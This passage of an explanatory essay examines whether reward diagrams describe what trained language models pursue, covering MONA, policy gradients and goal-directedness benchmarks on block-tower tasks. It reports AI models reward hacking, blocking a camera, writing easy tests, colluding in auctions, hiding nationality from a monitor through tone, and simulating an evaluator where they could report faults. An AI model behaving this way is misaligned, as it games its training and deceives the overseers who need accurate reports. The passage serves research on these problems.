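Both papers draw the reward as a utility node, but neither claims that the trained model will pursue it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is explicitly about models that learn another goal. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive created by reinforcement learning, and a model that has acquired a "character" may hack rewards for other reasons. They also cite Richard Ngo's warning that a model trained for the short term could still learn to optimise within its context.

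The way training works gives good reason for this caution. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change to the model's weights after an action is proportional to

reward × ∇ log π(action | observations).

The gradient (∇) is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move. The formula does not require the model to receive the reward as an input, represent it, or aim for it. A model might write thorough tests to score well, to produce working code, or out of habit. If it writes the same tests with the same probability in all three cases, it gets the same reward, so training does not directly favour one motive over another. The motives may lead to different behaviour once the scoring changes.

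A defender of the diagrams can reply that an incentive describes what training reinforces, whatever goal the model ends up with. This is almost literally true of MONA, which splits each episode into single steps and updates the model on each step's own reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score for the code also reinforces the easy tests that made it possible. MONA removes this reinforcement of the tests, which corresponds to the path missing from its diagram.

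Another experiment on the grid supports this reading. Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking it and learned to push in one box. The agent already knew the hack, so MONA must have changed what training reinforced as well as what the agent tried.

An incentive doesn't always lead to the corresponding behaviour. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each knew the most it could pay, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. They could have earned more by letting the bidder with the higher limit win at a very low price. Both models sometimes tried to coordinate, in one case by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. Their rewards rose when they did this, but they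 eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, which a correct diagram of the incentives would not have predicted. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which was more complicated than in the other experiments.

The diagram also treats the steps as separate decisions, but one network makes all of them. Reinforcing a habit at the coding step could therefore change how the model writes tests, even though no reward passes between the two steps. Training can also reinforce behaviour only in the situations it includes. When the engineer's labels are correct, they reinforce honest answers and answers that simulate her evaluation equally, so we can't predict from what training reinforces which kind the model will give when she starts to make mistakes.

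### Measuring how hard a model tries

Whether a model pursues a given goal is partly an empirical question. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a task. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure from an earlier section, can give a low score to a model that tries hard but lacks skill. The newer measure corrects for skill:

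GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance).

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17.1 cm. The model achieves 2.1 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices, so its score is 0.7. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

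To measure a model's capabilities, the researchers test each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the full task by a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

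There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering* was the two-block tower task.
- *Cognitive effort* meant dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute* added the job of building those towers, with a 20% chance that an action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The *combined* task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

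The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and it is uncertain whether they fell short. Both also scored very highly on the plan-and-execute task, although neither did it perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the tower.

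The models usually failed because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading per block and noted that it should probably take more, but built a poor tower without doing so. For a 10 cm block, averaging four readings instead of taking one reduces the standard error from 1 cm to 0.5 cm.

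Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do. The length of the conversation didn't explain most of the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when taken through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to do the whole task. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks and, with some exceptions, on two other measures of persistence. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least on tasks involving blocks.

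A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. If its developers trained it to keep its answers short, for example, it may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, which differs from the reward in a training diagram. A perfect score for building towers would show that the model pursues the tasks people give it, but not that it pursues the approval its developers rewarded in training.

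These results are also old. They come from models of early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, tested a language model agent with altered environments and tasks that had several goals. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent that responds to a false goal doesn't simply maximise the utility a modeller would draw for it. The study covers one agent, so it can't replace a broader comparison of current models.

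### Training pressure, behaviour or neither

A diagram of a language model is easiest to defend as a prediction about what training will reinforce. To justify it, the modeller needs to know what earns a reward, which actions each reward reinforces and how the evaluator reached a judgement. She can then say, without claiming that the model wants anything, that MONA doesn't reward a model for making its next step easier by writing an easy test, provided that the approval doesn't depend on later results.

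Using the diagram to describe the finished model's behaviour requires testing that model. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues showed that changing only the nationality changed the ordinary model's decisions. This justified an arrow from nationality to the decision, but not a utility node, because a fixed habit could produce the same response.

To test which goal a model has, a developer needs a case where the candidate goals favour different answers. For the code-labelling model, she could plant faults that the evaluator would miss. If the model detects them when asked to find faults but labels the code correct when it expects the evaluator to judge its answer, it is probably simulating the evaluator. If it reports the faults, she has ruled out one kind of simulator for faults of that type. She can't plant faults that nobody understands, which are the ones developers most need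 the model to report.

A language model learns from a large body of text, then from several rounds of training with different rewards, and finally receives a task in a prompt. A diagram that shows only the last reward leaves out whatever the model learned earlier, and may support neither kind of claim. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The best policy was then to state nationality openly in the summary, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed it only through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and so rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned the extra reward.
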